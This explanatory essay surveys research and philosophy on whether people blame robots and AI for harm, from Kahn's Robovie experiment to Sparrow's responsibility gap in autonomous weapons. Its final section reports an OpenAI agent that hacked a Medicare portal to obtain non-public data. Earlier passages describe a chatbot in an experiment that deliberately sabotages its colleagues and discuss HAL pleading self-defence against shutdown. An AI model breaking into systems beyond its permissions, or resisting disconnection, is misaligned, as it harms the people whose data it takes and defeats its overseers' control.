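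Kahn's interviewers avoided using pronouns for Robovie, which led to awkward questions such as "Is Robovie aware Robovie is in the lab?", but the students quoted in the coding manual mostly said "he" anyway. Robovie was also asserting its authority over the students, and people may judge such behaviour differently in men and women. Nobody has shown that Robovie's perceived gender affected the ratings, but changing only its voice and name would be an inexpensive way to check.

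### Whether people blame robots less than humans

The result does not hold across all of these experiments. It depends on what the robot did and on whether the researchers counted people who refuse to blame machines.

| Study | What the robot did | Blame compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Gave a false score and withheld $20 | Lower |
| Malle and Scheutz, first and third experiments | Sacrificed one miner to save four | Lower for a mechanical robot |
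| Malle and Scheutz, first and third experiments | Let four miners die | Slightly higher for a mechanical robot |
| Starr and colleagues | Advised a repairman | Higher among people who accepted it as a target of blame |
| Stuart and Kneer | Polluted groundwater | Somewhat lower in three of four versions |

Only Kahn's participants had lost anything themselves, while the others read a short story about strangers. That loss could have raised blame in Kahn's study, since anger was associated with blame even among people who had merely listened to Nao's story in the laboratory. Being in the room could also have lowered blame, because, as Lee and colleagues suggest, people who have met the experimenters may be more careful to behave politely than anonymous participants online.

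A story can also state that the robot makes its own decisions and knows about the danger. Robovie's students had to work such things out from its behaviour alone, and some of them blamed themselves. But they had spent 15 minutes with a robot that answered them, while readers had to imagine one from a few words or a drawing.

Each reader also judged only one agent, whereas each student rated a human, Robovie and a vending machine in turn. A reader who gives a robot a 5 may mean "a lot, for a robot", while another who gives a human a 5 may be applying a higher standard. Someone who rates both has to put them on the same scale. This makes Kahn's ranking easier to interpret in that respect, but rating several agents also encourages people to spread out their answers.

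To separate these explanations, researchers would need to present the same wrong in several ways. Some people could lose the $20 to Robovie, others could watch from the room, and others could see a video or read a description. A human scorer would follow the same script in a matching set of groups. If only the people who lost money blamed Robovie heavily, the loss would be the likely cause. If those who watched in person blamed it just as much, seeing the robot in person would matter more than losing the money.

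## Who answers for the harm when people blame the machine

Kahn and his co-authors applied what they learned from an argument over $20 to war. They expected many people to hold social robots partly accountable for harm. The University of Washington reports that they therefore argued that the Laws of Armed Conflict, the rules on how armies may fight, should consider both the chain of command that controls military robots and the moral accountability of the robots themselves. In a passage that TIME quotes, they say only that it is "possible" that most people will see a robot that kills civilians by accident as "partly, in some way, morally accountable".

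Kahn also worried more broadly about drones and other robotic weapons. He told the university that they distance people from war, can numb them to suffering and make war more likely. The Robovie experiment did not test whether such weapons make war more likely, and they could do so even if nobody blamed machines for harm.

### From a lost prize to a dead civilian

If an army deployed a robot like Robovie, it would talk with people, as it did in the experiment, and killing a civilian would be unfair, as withholding the prize was. The soldiers who worked beside it would be in the position closest to the students', but its victims usually wouldn't have chatted with it or heard it claim to be responsible. Their relatives would judge it from reports, much as participants in online experiments judge robots from short stories.

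Most weapons with some autonomy also look nothing like Robovie. Philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) lists cruise missiles, torpedoes, submersibles and uninhabited aircraft. A missile that picks its own target makes a more serious decision than a vending machine does, but it can't reply when someone argues with it.

People may also judge a robot differently when someone dies. Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed a robot slightly less when its pollution made people ill, possibly because they looked for a responsible human instead. According to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*, robots had caused a handful of accidental deaths by the time of Kahn's study, and the robot was not blamed for any of them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, describes one from 1981, when a malfunctioning robotic arm at a Kawasaki plant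 in Japan crushed a repairman who had not shut it down properly. But a factory arm has no face or voice, so such cases don't show whether people would blame a humanoid robot that killed someone.

Kahn's students also had few others to blame. They did not rate the people who had built or programmed Robovie. After a killing in war, people could blame an officer, a manufacturer or a government, and might assign them some of the accountability that the students gave Robovie.

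### Whether a machine can deserve the blame

If a survey found that most civilians blamed military robots, lawmakers would have a practical reason to care, since an officer might find it easy to blame the robot and a victim's family might accept this. They would not yet have a reason to put the robot on trial. The proposal to consider robots' moral accountability could mean preparing for what people will believe or treating the robots as culpable, and Kahn's evidence supports only the first.

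Sparrow argues that a machine could not deserve the blame. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, because killing people when no one can answer for it treats them like vermin. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no error. It knows that they are surrendering and has a reason to kill them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow considers who could answer for the aircraft's attack and rejects every candidate.

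| Candidate | Reason to hold them responsible | Sparrow's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers | They designed the system | They may have warned the buyer of the risk, and they cannot predict or control a machine that learns from experience |
| The commanding officer | The officer accepted the risk, as with artillery that may miss | The machine chose the target, so the officer would answer for a decision outside his or her control |
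| The machine | It made the decision | Nobody can punish something that cannot suffer |

Sparrow thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubts armies would keep the requirement. Combat may become too fast for people to follow, and an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its operator. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to tell friend from foe.

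Sparrow's objection to blaming the machine bears most directly on Robovie. He argues that holding someone morally responsible means treating them as someone it is appropriate to blame or praise, and so to punish or reward. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered and its suffering mattered to us. If it later turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. Sparrow believes machines will never meet this condition. If they did, sending them to war would no longer spare lives, because we would have to mourn them as we do human soldiers.

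He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to bear full responsibility. When a machine causes harm and no human seems to deserve the blame, philosophers call it a responsibility gap.

Kahn's finding challenges Sparrow's claim that we "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine. In Kahn's study, 65 percent of the students accepted the idea to some degree, many of them without believing that Robovie had emotions. By Sparrow's standard, they blamed something that nobody could punish. They may have been wrong, or they may have used "accountable" in a weaker sense, meaning that Robovie had made a bad decision and ought to correct it. In either case, the finding doesn't affect Sparrow's argument about suffering, which depends on what machines can feel. Sparrow also allows that destroying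 a robot might satisfy a desire for revenge without punishing anyone.

His case against blaming the officer is weaker. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies that we can use the military chain of command to settle who is responsible. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) points out that the law already requires commanders to foresee, within reason, what their weapons will do. Commanders who choose to deploy a system they cannot predict have therefore done wrong before it fires, even though they may not control its choice of target.

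This answers much of Sparrow's worry about punishing officers unfairly. But it makes the officer guilty only of recklessness, and the aircraft in Sparrow's example did something worse by killing surrendering soldiers on purpose. Anyone who thinks the victims' families are owed a culprit for that decision will still see a gap in responsibility. Schieman fears the opposite, that many of us could come to share the blame when machines acting on our behalf kill wrongfully.

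Dennett applies a different test to the machine itself, the criminal law's requirement of *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. His essay, which first appeared in the 1990s as "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?", considers HAL, the spaceship computer that kills crew members in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Mens rea* can consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence. It does not require remorse, so a murderer who feels nothing is no less guilty. A lack of emotion would therefore not excuse Robovie, whereas Sparrow would not hold it responsible at all if it could not suffer.

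Dennett argues that a machine would need "higher-order intentionality" to be morally responsible, meaning the capacity to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. He contrasts HAL with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. Dennett holds that Deep Blue had goals and beliefs about the chessboard, and he credits it, rather than its programmers, with the win. But it could not examine or criticise its own way of thinking, so he denies that it could be morally responsible. A responsible machine would also need to know enough about human life to understand what it was doing to people.

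Even a machine that passed this test might have an excuse. Dennett considers insanity, brainwashing and duress, and suggests that HAL could plead self-defence because the crew planned to disconnect it. In discussing brainwashing, he says that responsible agents must be open to reasons and new evidence. Robovie kept to its count whatever students showed it, so on Dennett's account the stubbornness that provoked them would help to excuse it.

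Students who believed that Robovie could think were not thereby judging it blameworthy in Dennett's sense, because a machine could think in a limited way, as Deep Blue did, and still not be blameworthy. The real Robovie matches the first way Dennett lists that HAL might exist, with an ordinary man hidden behind the machinery, which he also calls the Wizard of Oz. If anyone deserved blame for withholding the $20, it was the researchers behind Robovie, but the students could not have known this.

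The legal philosopher John Danaher extended the problem to punishment in 2016, describing a "retribution gap" in which people want to punish someone for a harm but no fitting target exists. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley places this gap in the same debate as Sparrow's argument, which he calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

The Robovie study supports only part of Danaher's account. Students blamed a machine that may have been an unfit target, but their accountability ratings didn't measure a wish to punish, and most said they could forgive Robovie. Lee and colleagues did ask about punishment, and their participants had little desire to punish Nao. If people blame robots without much wanting to punish them, the gap may be smaller than Danaher feared. It would be more dangerous if serious harm brought back the wish to punish and people directed it at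 whichever human was nearest.

### Whether blaming the machine lets people off

TIME concluded from Kahn's result that if robots are to blame, then in effect nobody is. This assumes that people have a fixed amount of blame to divide. Suppose they would rate a company's blame at 8 out of 10 for harm done by its ordinary software. If an AI agent did the harm and they gave it 3, the company would get 5 if the total were fixed, but would still get 8 if people added the agent's blame to the company's.

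In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked about the parties Kahn had left out. Across three studies, 1,153 participants judged how much they blamed AI systems that had made harmful decisions, and how much they blamed the systems' designers and users. The first study varied whether the system explained its decision. Simple explanations made no difference to how much people blamed anyone, although some engineers and lawyers hope that explanations will keep humans answerable. When the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example by citing race or gender, people blamed the designers and users more, but did not blame the machine more.

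In the other two studies, the researchers varied how harmful the decision seemed and tried to vary how autonomous the system seemed. They failed to change perceived autonomy, so they turned to participants' written reasons. Across the studies, judgments of unfairness mainly increased blame for designers, and judgments of harm mainly increased blame for users. Neither had much effect on blame for the machine, which depended on whether a participant thought a machine could be a suitable target for blame. Those who didn't think so declined to blame it, and the rest blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans.

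This weakens the idea that students held Robovie accountable because it was unfair. The two groups in Lima's studies also resemble the students who did not hold Robovie accountable and those who held it at least somewhat accountable. But Lima's participants judged decisions about other people, and people may find unfairness harder to disregard when they lose a prize themselves.

The results are fairly reassuring about whether humans escape blame. Lima and colleagues found high blame for both designers and users, which fits the idea that blaming a machine adds to the total blame better than the idea that people divide up a fixed amount. This isn't proof, because people who readily blame machines may be harsher on everyone. The researchers also mention an early study in which people blamed users less when a machine explained its mistake. They warn that AI systems could become "responsibility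 shields" that absorb blame humans deserve, and that powerful people could use explanations to shift blame in this way.

People can also overlook those responsible by extending blame from one machine to others. In the first of two online experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis had 720 people read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to create an excuse for its late work, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act morally and immorally, and how much moral concern it deserved. They also rated human or chatbot assistants in general on the same measures.

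The sabotage lowered people's opinion of the assistant and of its whole group about equally, whether the assistant was a human or a chatbot. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the group widened to all humans or all AIs. The sabotage still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but it no longer lowered their opinion of humans in general. Participants judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human, so the double standard against AIs applied to the group.

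These ratings measure suspicion more than blame, since nobody held other AIs responsible for the sabotage. The suspicion could still weaken the pressure on whoever was at fault. If one company's agent causes harm and the public concludes that AIs are untrustworthy, careful companies' reputations will suffer too. Manoli and colleagues cite similar results from 13 experiments on government welfare programmes, in which an AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's mistake lowered their opinion of other humans.

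### An AI agent breaches a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

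The agent carried out the break-in, but blaming it would not excuse the human delays that followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not email the Australian agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September. The agency overlooked the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

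In ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Rod McGuirk calls the agent "rogue", a word that suggests a wrongdoer acting alone. But officials directed their complaints at the company. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long to report the breach. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor.

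We can't infer from officials' reactions how accountable the public would consider the agent. A government can fine a company but gains little by blaming software, so its choice of target reflects what it can enforce. Australians might hold the agent partly accountable as well, as the students did with Robovie, or they might not, because it had no body and never spoke to the people whose portal it entered.

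ABC News reported in November that it was unclear whether the breach had violated any Australian law, and Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges for that reason. The government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaking safety rules or failing to report incidents quickly. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider reforming the criminal law. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to plead ignorance that "the computer was loaded", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

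One suggested offence, "failure to prevent", would apply when a company's AI model engages in harmful conduct that the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop. Like Filler's argument about commanders, it judges people on the precautions they took. A court could convict the company without proof that anyone there wanted the breach, and without deciding whether the agent had a guilty mind. If the company had taken every reasonable step and the agent still broke in, the offence would not apply, and Sparrow's question about who should answer would remain.
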